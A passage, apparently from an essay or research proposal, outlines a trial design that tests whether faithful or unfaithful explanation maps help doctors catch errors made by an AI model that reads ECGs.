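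With a model that is right 80% of the time, each doctor would have to read 100 ECGs to see 20 errors. Including extra errors would shorten the session, but doctors who noticed that a third of the predictions were wrong would trust the model less than they would in practice. A few short sessions over several weeks would be better and would also show whether doctors stop looking at the maps once they are used to them.

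Half the doctors in each group of the trial should record their own diagnosis before they see the prediction, because committing to an answer may make them less willing to follow the model. All of them should have a realistic time limit and the patient's history, which Grundgeiger's physicians lacked. The trial should include both residents and specialists, since their trust changed differently in Siena.

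If doctors who see faithful maps catch more errors than those who see unfaithful ones, developers will have a clinical reason to test and improve faithfulness. If both kinds of map help equally, the benefit probably comes from prompting doctors to look at the ECG again, and a written reminder to check the P waves might work just as well.
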